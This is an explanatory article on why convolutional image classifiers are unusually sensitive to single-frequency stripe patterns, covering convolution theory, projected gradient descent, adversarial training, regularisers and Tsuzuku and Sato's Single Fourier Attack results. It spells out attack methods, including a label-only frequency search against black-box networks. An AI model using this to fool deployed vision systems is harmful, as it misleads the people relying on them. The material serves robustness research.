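# Sensitivity of convolutional networks to input structure, and regularisers that reduce it

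## What does it mean for a convolutional network to be sensitive to input structure?

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model that passes an image through many layers of small filters and outputs a label such as "cat" or "lorry". Adding certain faint, regular patterns, such as stripes, to an image changes the label much more often than adding random noise of the same size. Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, tested four networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Adding the same striped pattern to every photograph changed 35 to 50 per cent of the predictions, depending on the network, while random noise changed 8 to 12 per cent.

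Structural sensitivity is a convolutional network's strong response to particular patterns, chiefly waves of a single frequency, to the extent that the response comes from convolution itself. These waves look like stripes over an image, and a person can still recognise the objects under them. Tsuzuku and Sato argued that the network's response comes from convolution.

### Filters and layers

A greyscale image is a grid of numbers, one per pixel, from 0 for black to 255 for white. A colour image has three such grids, called channels, one each for red, green and blue. Researchers usually divide these values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. CIFAR-10, a widely used benchmark with ten classes, has colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, so each image contains 3,072 numbers. An ImageNet photograph at the usual 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528.

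A filter is a much smaller grid of numbers, its weights. The network lays the filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value underneath, adds up the products and records the sum. Then it slides the filter along by a pixel and repeats. D2L's *Convolutions for Images*, a chapter of an online textbook, has a small example. The image has the rows 0 1 2, 3 4 5 and 6 7 8, and the filter has the rows 0 1 and 2 3. In the top left corner the sum is 0×0 + 1×1 + 3×2 + 4×3 = 19. The other three positions give 25, 37 and 43. (Strictly, this operation is cross-correlation, since true convolution flips the filter first. Because the network learns its weights from data, the difference has no effect on its output.)

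Even a filter with just two weights, 1 and −1 side by side, responds differently to different patterns. It subtracts each pixel from its left-hand neighbour, so its output on a flat grey area is zero. On the finest possible vertical stripes, with columns alternately one unit above and one unit below the average, the output alternates between 2 and −2, twice the amplitude of the stripes. On horizontal stripes the output is zero again. A filter's gain at a given frequency is the factor by which it multiplies the amplitude of a wave of that frequency. This filter has a gain of 2 for the finest vertical stripes and 0 for horizontal ones.

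Real networks add a few more parts:

- A layer holds many filters, and each one reads all the channels coming in and produces one new channel.
- The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero.
- Batch normalisation rescales and shifts each channel to keep its values in a steady range, using fixed factors once training is over.
- The stride is the number of pixels the filter moves at each step, so a stride of 2 halves the height and width of the output.
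- Pooling shrinks a channel by replacing each small block of values with their average or their maximum.

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, a single number that measures its mistakes on labelled images. At each step, the training procedure uses the gradient to change every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight. An attacker can also compute the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel, and most of the attacks below depend on these slopes.

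### Images as sums of waves

The stripes in the opening example are a wave. In one dimension a wave has the form $A\sin(2\pi ux+\varphi)$, where $A$ is its amplitude (how strong it is), $u$ its frequency (how often it repeats) and $\varphi$ its phase (how far it is shifted sideways). Any signal can be built by adding such waves together. *Image Processing II* (Nayar, 2022) shows that eight smooth waves add up to a close approximation of a square wave, a signal that jumps between two levels. The Fourier transform finds the waves in a signal, and its inverse rebuilds the signal from them without loss.

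Any image is a weighted sum of striped waves called Fourier basis functions. Each wave has two frequencies, one across and one down, which together determine the spacing and direction of its stripes. On a 32-pixel-wide image, the slowest horizontal wave completes one cycle across the width, while the fastest alternates from column to column and completes sixteen. Low spatial frequencies carry large, diffuse features, and high ones carry small details. UMass Boston's *Fourier analysis* illustrates this with blurred and sharpened pictures of a kitchen.

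People and networks use these frequencies differently. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained and tested ImageNet networks on heavily filtered photographs. Accuracy exceeded 30 per cent on photographs that kept only the lowest frequencies and looked like blobs of colour. When only the highest frequencies were left, the detail was nearly invisible to people, but accuracy reached 50 per cent. The same group found the stripe effect independently of Tsuzuku and Sato. Their test adds one wave at a time and records the error rate for each. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) uses this test on CIFAR-10 to compare sparse networks, in which most weights are zero.

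### The size of a perturbation

Comparing stripes with noise "of the same size" requires a measure of size. A perturbation $\delta$ is the grid of numbers that someone adds to an image, and two measures, or norms, dominate the literature:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\delta_i^2}$$

The L-infinity norm of a perturbation is the largest change it makes to any single pixel value. A limit of 8/255 lets an attacker change every pixel value by up to 8 steps on its 255-step scale, about 3 per cent of the range. This is a common limit for CIFAR-10. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

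The L2 norm adds up change over the whole image, and it can rank perturbations in the opposite order from the L-infinity norm. Switching one of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image from 0 to 1 gives a perturbation of size 1 in both norms. Moving all 3,072 by 8/255 gives an L-infinity norm of 0.03 but an L2 norm of 1.74. The L2 norm of such a change also grows with image size, reaching about 12 for an ImageNet photograph.

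Comparing published figures therefore requires some care. Tsuzuku and Sato limited their ImageNet waves to 10/255 in L-infinity. Yin and colleagues fixed the L2 norm at 15.7 in their ImageNet tests and report error rates above 90 per cent under some waves. Spread over the 224 × 224 pixels of one colour channel, that norm gives a typical change of about 18/255 per pixel, against about 7/255 for a smooth wave that peaks at 10/255. The higher percentage that Yin and colleagues report is therefore partly due to a stronger wave.

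### What the attacker knows

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a model give a wrong answer. Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows. Under definitions from the US standards agency NIST (2025), which match common usage, a white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture and training data. Few real attackers know this much, but researchers study white-box attacks to learn how badly a model can fail. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs.

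In a transferred attack, an attacker who does not know the target model's internals trains a substitute, runs a white-box attack on it, and uses the resulting images against the target. This works to the extent that different networks share weaknesses. Structural sensitivity attracts interest partly because a weakness built into convolution would be common to every network that uses it.

"Universal" refers to how many images a single perturbation works on. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, computed such perturbations with full access to a network. Their algorithm goes through a set of images one by one. Whenever the current perturbation fails to change the network's prediction, the algorithm finds the smallest addition that would change it, adds it, and trims the total back to the size limit. On CaffeNet, an early ImageNet network, the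 result changed 85 per cent of predictions, while random perturbations of equal L2 norm changed 10 per cent. A perturbation computed on another network, VGG-19, also transferred, changing more than half the predictions of each of the five other networks they tried.

The Single Fourier Attack, Tsuzuku and Sato's name for the stripe method, is also universal but far simpler. The attacker chooses only the frequency of one wave, and can do this by trying different frequencies and checking which labels the network predicts.

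### Optimised attacks and adversarial training

A white-box attacker can do much better than choose from a list of waves. The standard tool is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the usual yardstick. It repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\left(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\right)$$

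Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the network's weights and $L$ the loss. The gradient gives the direction in which to change each pixel value to raise the loss. The attack moves every value by a small step $\alpha$ in that direction, and the projection $\Pi$ then pulls back any value that has changed by more than the size limit. The attack increases the loss, despite the "descent" in its name. In *Absum*, Kanai, Ida and colleagues (2019) used steps of 2/255 within a limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Four steps in a constant direction reach the edge of the allowed range, and the attack uses the remaining steps, up to 100 in their evaluation, to look for a better combination of pixel changes.

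PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues tested it by starting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of five images. For each image, the final losses were close together, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would do little better, though they acknowledged that isolated, much worse perturbations might exist.

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training procedure:

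$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right]$$

For each batch of images, adversarial training uses PGD to search for the perturbations within the allowed set $S$ that raise the loss most, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network classified 46 per cent of images correctly under their strongest white-box attacks and more than 64 per cent under transferred attacks. Because accuracy depends so much on the attack, a robustness figure means little unless the attack is named. Adversarial training is slow because each training step includes a multi-step attack, and it usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

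Percentages such as 46 and 64 are robust accuracies, the share of perturbed inputs that the model labels correctly under a stated attack of a stated size. The percentages for stripes were fool ratios, the share of inputs on which the perturbation changes the prediction, whether or not the original prediction was right. One does not determine the other. If a network is right on 90 of 100 images and a perturbation changes 20 of its answers, robust accuracy could be anything from 70 per cent, if all 20 had been right, to 90 per cent, if 10 of the 20 had been wrong and became right.

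### Regularisation

Adversarial training is expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper ways to make a network less sensitive. A regulariser is a term or constraint added to training to favour models with a wanted property. The two most familiar examples penalise large weights:

$$\text{weight decay: } L+\lambda\sum_i w_i^2 \qquad\qquad \text{L1: } L+\lambda\sum_i|w_i|$$

$\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the loss. Weight decay shrinks each weight in proportion to its size, so small weights hardly move. L1 pushes every weight towards zero at the same rate, whatever its size, and many weights end at exactly zero. (L1 and L2 here refer to norms of the network's weights, while the norms in the size limits above measure the change to the image.) Either penalty can make a network less sensitive, because a filter with smaller weights responds less strongly to every pattern,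 including waves. But the network also needs its weights to distinguish cats from lorries, and with a large enough $\lambda$ it can no longer fit its training data.

### Three questions that need separate evidence

To test whether a network is sensitive to waves, researchers can add waves of a fixed size to its input, one frequency at a time, and compare the fool ratio with that of equally large noise. The result applies only to the type of model tested. Results for multimodal language models, which take in images along with text, are mixed. In *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), noise at the frequencies to which a model was most sensitive lowered accuracy much more than equally large noise at other frequencies. In *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), low-frequency, high-frequency and full-spectrum noise all made answers about equally unstable. These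 results may be compatible, because the broad frequency bands in the second study could hide a narrow peak in sensitivity.

Testing whether a regulariser reduces sensitivity requires comparing networks that differ only in the penalty. The comparison must also include accuracy on clean images, because a network that gave every image the same label would have a fool ratio of zero.

Reducing a network's sensitivity to wave patterns may not stop an attacker who optimises against the new network. A wave test on CIFAR-10 tries about a thousand fixed patterns, whereas PGD can adjust 3,072 numbers separately for each image, using the regularised network's gradients. If the regulariser blocks one kind of pattern, PGD can look for another. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, PGD restricted to low frequencies succeeded on 79 per cent of 400 samples and PGD restricted to high frequencies on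 82 per cent, both at 8/255. NIST describes many defences that seemed to work against weak attacks but failed against stronger ones, including 13 that one research team defeated with attacks tailored to each.

Kanai and colleagues proposed Absum, a regulariser that penalises the absolute value of the sum of each filter's weights. It made networks less sensitive to single waves, but it added protection against white-box PGD only when they combined it with adversarial training. They explain this result by saying that structural sensitivity accounts for only some of the ways a convolutional network can fail.

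## Why does convolution respond most to waves of particular frequencies?

Without its ReLU, a convolutional layer is linear, so doubling the input doubles the output, and the output for a sum of two images is the sum of their separate outputs. A matrix can therefore represent the layer. Because the same filter slides over the whole image, this matrix has a regular pattern, which means that waves pass through the layer without changing frequency.

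### From a sliding filter to a matrix

Take a row of only four pixels and the earlier filter with the weights 1 and −1. The last pixel has no right-hand neighbour to subtract, so the layer needs a rule for the edge. Under wrap-around padding it uses the first pixel, as if the row were a ring. The layer then multiplies the row by

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&0&0\\0&1&-1&0\\0&0&1&-1\\-1&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

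This matrix is circulant, which means each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front.

The finest stripes double in strength, as before. A wave of half that frequency, (1, 0, −1, 0), becomes (1, 1, −1, −1), which is the same wave, √2 times stronger and shifted by half a pixel. A single bright pixel, (1, 0, 0, 0), becomes (1, 0, 0, −1), which is not a scaled or shifted copy of the input.

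An N × N image can be written as a column of N² numbers. The convolution matrix then has N² rows and N² columns. It consists of circulant blocks arranged in a circulant pattern, so it is called doubly block circulant. For a 32 × 32 channel, the matrix has more than a million entries, but a 3 × 3 filter fills only nine places in each row, always with the same nine weights.

### Why waves keep their frequency

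An eigenvector of a matrix is an input that the matrix merely multiplies by a number, its eigenvalue. Complex numbers make it easy to show that waves are eigenvectors here. Since $e^{i\theta}=\cos\theta+i\sin\theta$, shifting a complex wave sideways is the same as multiplying it by a complex number. Let the wave have $u$ cycles across the image and $v$ cycles down it, and let $K_{p,q}$ be the filter's weight at offset $(p,q)$. The output at pixel $(x,y)$ is

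$$\sum_{p,q}K_{p,q}\,e^{2\pi i\left(u(x+p)+v(y+q)\right)/N}=\left(\sum_{p,q}K_{p,q}\,e^{2\pi i(up+vq)/N}\right)e^{2\pi i(ux+vy)/N}$$

The bracket on the right does not depend on $x$ or $y$. The layer therefore multiplies the whole wave by one number, whatever the filter's weights. Van Betteray, Rottmann and Kahl (2025), in *LFA applied to CNNs*, use the same short derivation. The size of that number is the gain:

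$$g(u,v)=\left|\sum_{p,q}K_{p,q}\,e^{2\pi i(up+vq)/N}\right|$$

Singular vectors and singular values make it possible to compare waves with all other patterns. Any matrix has a set of perpendicular inputs of length 1 whose outputs are also perpendicular to one another. These inputs are its (right) singular vectors, and the lengths of their outputs are its singular values. The largest singular value is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any input.

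Different waves are perpendicular both before and after a wrap-around convolution, so they are singular vectors and their gains are the singular values. Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018), in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*, prove this from first principles. If $\hat\delta(u,v)$ is the amount of each wave in a perturbation $\delta$, suitably scaled, then

$$\|A\delta\|_2^2=\sum_{u,v}g(u,v)^2\,|\hat\delta(u,v)|^2$$

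The output's squared size is a weighted sum of squared gains. For a perturbation of fixed L2 norm, the output is therefore largest when the whole perturbation lies at the frequency with the highest gain. If several frequencies share the highest gain, a mixture of waves at those frequencies produces an equally large output. Waves are the relevant patterns because the operation is a convolution, and the filter's weights determine which waves produce the largest output. A filter with a single non-zero weight, for example, has the same gain at every frequency and so favours none of them.

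This result assumes a limit on the L2 norm. Under an L-infinity limit, hard-edged stripes can produce a larger response than a smooth wave, because broad stripes contain about 27 per cent more of the fundamental frequency than a smooth wave with the same peak.

### Two filters worked in full

The averaging filter has nine weights of 1/9 and blurs an image. The Laplacian has 4 at the centre, −1 at the four adjacent positions and 0 at the corners, and it picks out edges. With $\theta=2\pi u/N$ and $\phi=2\pi v/N$, the sums in the gain formula simplify to

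$$\lambda_{\text{avg}}=\tfrac19(1+2\cos\theta)(1+2\cos\phi)\qquad\qquad\lambda_{\text{Lap}}=4-2\cos\theta-2\cos\phi$$

Their sizes are the gains. On a 32 × 32 image they include:

| Pattern | Cycles across, down | Averaging filter | Laplacian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat grey | 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Vertical stripes repeating every 8 pixels | 4, 0 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Finest vertical stripes | 16, 0 | 1/3 | 4 |
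| Finest checkerboard | 16, 16 | 1/9 | 8 |

The checkerboard is the highest diagonal frequency, and its row is easy to check by hand. Under the averaging filter, a window centred on a +1 holds five +1s and four −1s, which average 1/9. Under the Laplacian, the centre contributes 4 and each of the four adjacent −1s contributes 1, for a total of 8.

Random noise contains all frequencies in roughly equal amounts, so its typical gain is the root mean square of the gains at all frequencies, which equals the square root of the sum of the squared weights. This is 1/3 for the averaging filter and √20, or about 4.5, for the Laplacian. One layer's response to the wave with the highest gain is therefore only modestly larger than its response to noise of the same L2 norm, by a factor of 3 for the averaging filter and 1.8 for the Laplacian.

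### Many channels

Later layers often have hundreds of channels. A wave in one input channel still produces only waves of the same frequency, but it produces one in every output channel. For each frequency, a small matrix holds the responses between all pairs of channels:

$$P_{cd}(u,v)=\sum_{p,q}K_{p,q,c,d}\,e^{2\pi i(up+vq)/N}$$

Here $d$ is the input channel and $c$ is the output channel. Sedghi and colleagues proved that the layer's singular values are those of all these small matrices taken together. Each of the layer's singular vectors is a wave of one frequency, with its own strength and phase in each channel.

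A convolution's response also depends on how the wave is combined across input channels. Suppose an output channel computes the Laplacian of red minus the Laplacian of green. A grey checkerboard is equally strong in both colours, so the two terms cancel, whereas a checkerboard with opposite signs in red and green has a gain of 8√2, or about 11.3. The Single Fourier Attack adds the same wave to all three colour channels, so even at the best frequency it can miss the channel combination to which the first layer responds most.

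The small matrices also greatly reduce computation. Van Betteray and colleagues needed more than 400 seconds to find the singular values of the full matrix for a layer with 16 channels and a 32 × 32 input. They found all 1,048,576 singular values for a 256 × 256 input in 2.3 seconds by working one frequency at a time.

Sedghi and colleagues applied their version to ResNet V2, a published ImageNet network. The layers closest to the image had the largest spectral norms, and most layers had at least 10,000 singular values of 1 or more. Because these layers pass on or amplify thousands of patterns, high gain alone does not identify one dangerous wave.

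### Many layers

Tsuzuku and Sato extended the result to stacks of layers in a series of propositions, all for wrap-around padding and no ReLU.

When layers with a stride of 1 are stacked, their small matrices multiply at each frequency without mixing frequencies, so the whole stack still has single-wave singular vectors. With one channel, the gains multiply. Two Laplacians in a row multiply a checkerboard by 64 and typical noise by 26, and three multiply them by 512 and about 169. The ratio of the checkerboard's gain to the noise's is therefore 1.8 for one Laplacian, 2.5 for two and 3.0 for three. A stack can also respond most strongly to a frequency at which none of its individual filters has its strongest response. An averaging filter followed by a Laplacian responds most to the finest vertical or horizontal stripes, with a gain of 4/3, compared with 8/9 for the checkerboard and 0 for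 flat grey.

A skip connection, which adds a block's input to its output, preserves this structure. It adds 1 to the eigenvalue at each frequency, so a Laplacian with a skip connection has a gain of 1 on flat grey and 9 on the checkerboard. Batch normalisation also preserves the structure after training, because it then multiplies each channel by a fixed factor and adds a constant, which cancels when we subtract the output for an image from the output for its perturbed version.

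A layer with a stride of 2 keeps only every second column and row, so some waves that differed in the input become identical, an effect called aliasing. On a 32-pixel-wide image, for example, waves with 3 and 13 cycles both leave 3 cycles on the remaining 16 columns. Tsuzuku and Sato prove in the appendix of *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* that a stride of $s$ folds $s^2$ frequencies into one. A singular vector can then be a mixture of that many waves, or four for a stride of 2. Average pooling behaves the same way, since it is an averaging filter with a stride.

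Four waves still count as "a few", but a typical ImageNet network halves the image's width five times, from 224 pixels to 7, so up to 4^5 = 1,024 frequencies can fold together. The propositions therefore describe early layers much better than they describe a whole deep network.

### Why neighbouring frequencies get similar responses

The gain of a 3 × 3 filter changes gradually with frequency. Its formula contains only offsets of −1, 0 and 1, so it is a sum of slowly varying cosines and sines, which cannot produce a narrow peak. The Laplacian's gain, for example, ranges from 0 to 8, but moving one step in horizontal frequency changes it by at most 0.39 on a 32-pixel image and 0.06 on a 224-pixel image. A filter as large as the image could have a gain of 8 at one frequency and 0 at the next.

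Tsuzuku and Sato checked this by training 3 × 3 layers to respond as strongly as possible to one chosen wave on a 32 × 32 grid. The layers also responded strongly to waves of similar frequency. This helps an attacker who can only query a network, since a frequency that works fairly well suggests that a better one is nearby.

### What happens at the edges

Most image networks pad with zeros instead of wrapping around, so the matrix is no longer circulant. As *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023) points out, the Fourier result then no longer holds exactly. For example, applying the Laplacian to a checkerboard still gives a response of 8 inside the image, but gives 7 along the edges and 6 in the corners because neighbours are missing there.

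Treating zero padding as wrap-around introduces only a small error for large images. The zero-padded Laplacian has a spectral norm of 7.98 on a 32 × 32 grid and 7.24 on a 4 × 4 grid, against 8 with wrap-around. In layers with 16 channels, Van Betteray and colleagues also found clear differences between the two kinds of padding on small grids and almost none at 32 × 32. *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen, 2024) proves an upper limit on the zero-padded norm, calculated from the wrap-around matrices with a correction that shrinks as the image grows. *Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers* (2020) also approximates the layer with its wrap-around version when inputs are large. The approximation is weakest in the last layers, where 24 of the 49 positions in a 7 × 7 grid are on the border.

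### Are networks linear enough?

The propositions describe linear networks, which classify photographs poorly. Tsuzuku and Sato still apply the propositions to nonlinear networks, based on the hypothesis in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models.

The argument starts from a single score, $w^\top x$, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. A perturbation $\eta$ changes the score by $w^\top\eta$. If no value may change by more than $\epsilon$, an attacker can change the score most by raising every value with a positive weight by $\epsilon$ and lowering every value with a negative weight by $\epsilon$. With $n$ inputs and an average weight size of $m$, the score then moves by $\epsilon mn$. For a CIFAR-10 image, with $n=3{,}072$,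 $\epsilon=8/255$ and all weights of size 0.01, it moves by 0.96. Changes of the same size with random signs would typically move it by 0.017, because most of them cancel.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that ReLU networks inherit this weakness because their designers keep them nearly linear to make them easy to train. Their evidence was the fast gradient sign method, which is equivalent to a single PGD step of size $\epsilon$. If networks were highly non-linear, one straight step should often fail to cause an error. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a step of 0.25 made a multi-layer network misclassify 89.4 per cent of images. The hypothesis also explains why one perturbation can work on many images and many networks, because the perturbation's direction matters more than the starting point, and networks trained on the same task learn similar weights. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged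 that it does not account for all the errors that networks share.

In a general linear model, the weights can have any pattern, so the worst perturbation can too. Tsuzuku and Sato added convolution, which restricts the worst perturbation to waves.

Tanay and Griffin (2016) gave several arguments against the linear explanation in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They observed that the score $w^\top x$ grows with the number of pixels, as the perturbation's effect does, so the effect need not grow relative to the score. When they enlarged MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, the perturbations that fooled a linear classifier were just as visible as before. They also built a task that a linear model solves without any adversarial examples. The left half of every image is noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other.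 The model learns to ignore the left half, so changing its answer requires visibly lightening or darkening the right half. They argued that adversarial examples arise when the boundary between classes tilts so that it lies very close to the data.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) adds that some adversarial examples violate local linearity, and that classifiers that are less linear have not proved more robust.

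The objection about pixel counts barely weakens the argument for waves, because that argument compares patterns of equal size on the same image. The black-and-white task is a more serious objection. A linear model can be perfectly safe if it responds strongly in the directions that really distinguish the classes, and the circulant matrix contains no information about classes.

### What ReLU does to a wave

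A nearly linear network is also not necessarily close to a convolution. For a perturbation too small to switch any ReLU on or off, the network is exactly linear. But each ReLU passes some positions and blocks others, depending on the image. This amounts to multiplying each hidden channel by an irregular mask of ones and zeros, so the combined matrix is no longer circulant and frequencies mix. Even if Goodfellow and colleagues are right about linearity, single waves are guaranteed to be the strongest inputs only up to the first ReLU.

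Kechris, Dan and colleagues (2024), in *DC is all you need*, showed that ReLU keeps the original frequencies in a signal and adds a constant, along with higher frequencies that quickly weaken as frequency rises. Given a wave of amplitude 1 centred on zero, ReLU outputs that wave at half the amplitude, a constant of 0.32, a wave of twice the frequency with amplitude 0.21, and much weaker waves at higher frequencies. In a network that reads heart rate from an optical sensor, they found that the first three layers added multiples of the heart rate, and average pooling then removed the higher frequencies but left the constant. *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) similarly proves that a polynomial activation of degree $d$ multiplies the highest frequency in a signal by $d$.

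A wave may affect the label only through the constant it produces. Many networks end with global average pooling, which replaces each final channel by its average, and a wave averages to zero. In a purely linear network, pooling would therefore erase every wave that aliasing had not already turned into a constant, however large the filter's gain. With a ReLU, a wave on its own leaves a constant equal to its amplitude after filtering divided by π, so the average grows in proportion to the filter's gain at that frequency. The effect is smaller when the wave is added to an image. The ReLU passes the whole wave where the hidden values are well above zero and blocks it where they are well below, and neither changes the average. The average rises only where the wave is strong enough to push values across zero, which happens in more places when the gain is higher.

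Max pooling has a similar effect, although Tsuzuku and Sato's propositions do not cover it. On a checkerboard of 1s and −1s, average pooling over 2 × 2 blocks gives 0 everywhere and max pooling gives 1 everywhere, so both remove the alternating pattern.

### From a hidden layer to the label

A large change in a hidden layer need not change the prediction. The last layer gives each class $c$ a score $w_c^\top h$, where $h$ is the list of final hidden values, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. If a perturbation changes these values by $\Delta h$, the gap between the scores of classes $a$ and $b$ changes by $(w_a-w_b)^\top\Delta h$. A large $\Delta h$ does not change the predicted class if it raises all the scores equally or affects only values with little weight.

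Trained networks ignore a great deal of their input. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) describes transformations of the input that left the probabilities of all 1,000 ImageNet classes unchanged. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) found that networks are highly invariant to features that do not help distinguish the classes. A network could therefore amplify a wave in its first layer and discard it in a later one.

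There is also evidence that disturbing hidden layers often changes the label. In *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017) used Jacobians, matrices that describe how a hidden layer responds to small changes around a particular image. Unlike the circulant matrices, these include the effect of every ReLU up to that layer. They computed a generalised kind of singular vector on only 64 images and used it to build universal perturbations that changed more than 60 per cent of predictions on a set of 50,000.

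## Can a single wave fool a trained network?

The propositions in the previous section cover networks without ReLUs, so they cannot establish how a trained network will respond to a wave. In 2018, Tsuzuku and Sato tested this with their Single Fourier Attack, which adds one wave to every image in a dataset. They counted how many predictions changed.

### From a complex wave to stripes

The waves in the propositions are complex-valued, but pixel values are real numbers. The attack therefore adds two complex waves with opposite frequencies, $(u,v)$ and $(-u,-v)$, so that their imaginary parts cancel. On a grid $N$ pixels wide, the frequency $-u$ is the same as $N-u$. For example, on a 32-pixel-wide image, a complex wave with 31 cycles has the same pixel values as one with −1 cycle.

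The two waves also need conjugate coefficients, meaning complex numbers with the same real part and opposite imaginary parts. With $\theta=2\pi(ux+vy)/N$, the coefficients that Tsuzuku and Sato chose give

$$(1+i)e^{i\theta}+(1-i)e^{-i\theta}=2\cos\theta-2\sin\theta=2\sqrt2\cos(\theta+\pi/4)$$

The attack uses an ordinary striped wave, shifted by an eighth of a cycle. The shift is useful for the finest stripes, because an unshifted sine wave of that frequency is zero at every pixel. The attack scales the wave to the size limit, adds it to all three colour channels and clips any value outside 0 to 1.

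### Choosing the frequency from labels alone

To find a good frequency, the attacker adds a wave to each image in a batch, submits the original and altered versions to the network, and measures the share of labels that change, called the fool ratio. The attacker repeats this for other frequencies and keeps the one with the highest ratio. The search requires no gradients, training data or class probabilities.

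The Single Fourier Attack uses one wave rather than a mixture, so the attacker chooses only two integers and can try every combination to find the best one. By contrast, the universal perturbations of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues require the attacker to choose 150,528 numbers for an ImageNet photograph, using gradients from the target network or a substitute.

CIFAR-10 has 1,024 combinations of horizontal and vertical frequency, and ImageNet has 50,176. Testing every combination on 100 ImageNet images would take about five million queries, or half that if the attacker skips opposite frequencies, which give the same stripes in a different position. Tsuzuku and Sato suggest Bayesian optimisation, which needs fewer queries because earlier results guide the choice of which frequency to test next. It should work well here because neighbouring frequencies have similar effects.

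### Results on small images

Tsuzuku and Sato trained four kinds of convolutional network on five datasets of small images. LeNet is a small early design, VGG is a plain stack of layers, and WideResNet and DenseNet have connections that skip layers. They limited the L-infinity size of perturbations to 10/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes), and to 30/255 for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The table gives the fool ratio in per cent, first for random noise and then for the best wave.

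| Dataset | LeNet | WideResNet | VGG | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 / 0.4 | 55.8 / 90.2 | 0.0 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5.4 / 12.5 | 11.4 / 48.1 | 8.3 / 83.7 | 12.6 / 56.9 |
| SVHN | 3.1 / 64.9 | 5.2 / 90.8 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 4.6 / 50.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.0 / 63.3 | 8.1 / 82.3 | 6.8 / 72.2 | 5.4 / 50.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 13.0 / 83.4 | 26.4 / 93.7 | 25.9 / 95.8 | 22.5 / 72.3 |

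On CIFAR-10, the best wave changed between 50.7 and 82.3 per cent of predictions, while noise changed between 5.0 and 8.1 per cent. A network that guessed at random among the ten classes, or gave every striped image the same label, would change about 90 per cent of its predictions. The WideResNet result is close to that level.

Tsuzuku and Sato found that the networks were sensitive to waves at hundreds of frequencies. These waves are independent directions, since different waves are perpendicular. Changing one pixel at a time, by as much as the pixel range allows, had almost no effect on any network. On CIFAR-10, comparing waves with single-pixel changes is reasonably fair in L2 norm, because a wave that peaks at 10/255 has a norm of about 1.5 and changing all three channels of one pixel gives at most 1.7.

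The attack failed on three of the four MNIST networks, changing fewer than 1 per cent of their predictions even though the wave was three times as strong as on CIFAR-10. It changed 90.2 per cent of the predictions of the fourth, WideResNet, but random noise changed 55.8 per cent, so this network was also fragile to other perturbations. Tsuzuku and Sato suspect that networks learn the real shapes of the digits because MNIST is so easy and uniform.

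The result for VGG on SVHN is harder to interpret because the fool ratio is 0.0 under both noise and waves. The network may be robust, but one that had failed to train and gave every image the same label would also score 0.0. Telling these cases apart would require the clean accuracy, and the tables list only fool ratios.

Tsuzuku and Sato also noticed that LeNet and DenseNet were more robust than the other two networks, and attributed this to max pooling, which their propositions do not cover. This explanation seems doubtful because VGG also uses max pooling but had the highest fool ratio on CIFAR-100.

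### One wave for four ImageNet networks

The ImageNet test was stricter. Tsuzuku and Sato averaged the results of their frequency search over four networks and chose the single frequency with the highest average. They then used the same wave on every photograph and every network. The fool ratios at 10/255, in per cent, were:

| Network | Random noise | One wave | Hard-edged wave | Precomputed universal perturbation |
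|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 8.2 | 34.6 | 44.1 | 45.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 8.5 | 38.7 | 40.1 | 49.7 |
| VGG-16 | 11.5 | 49.7 | 53.3 | 64.8 |
| DenseNet | 9.5 | 36.8 | 39.5 | 56.0 |

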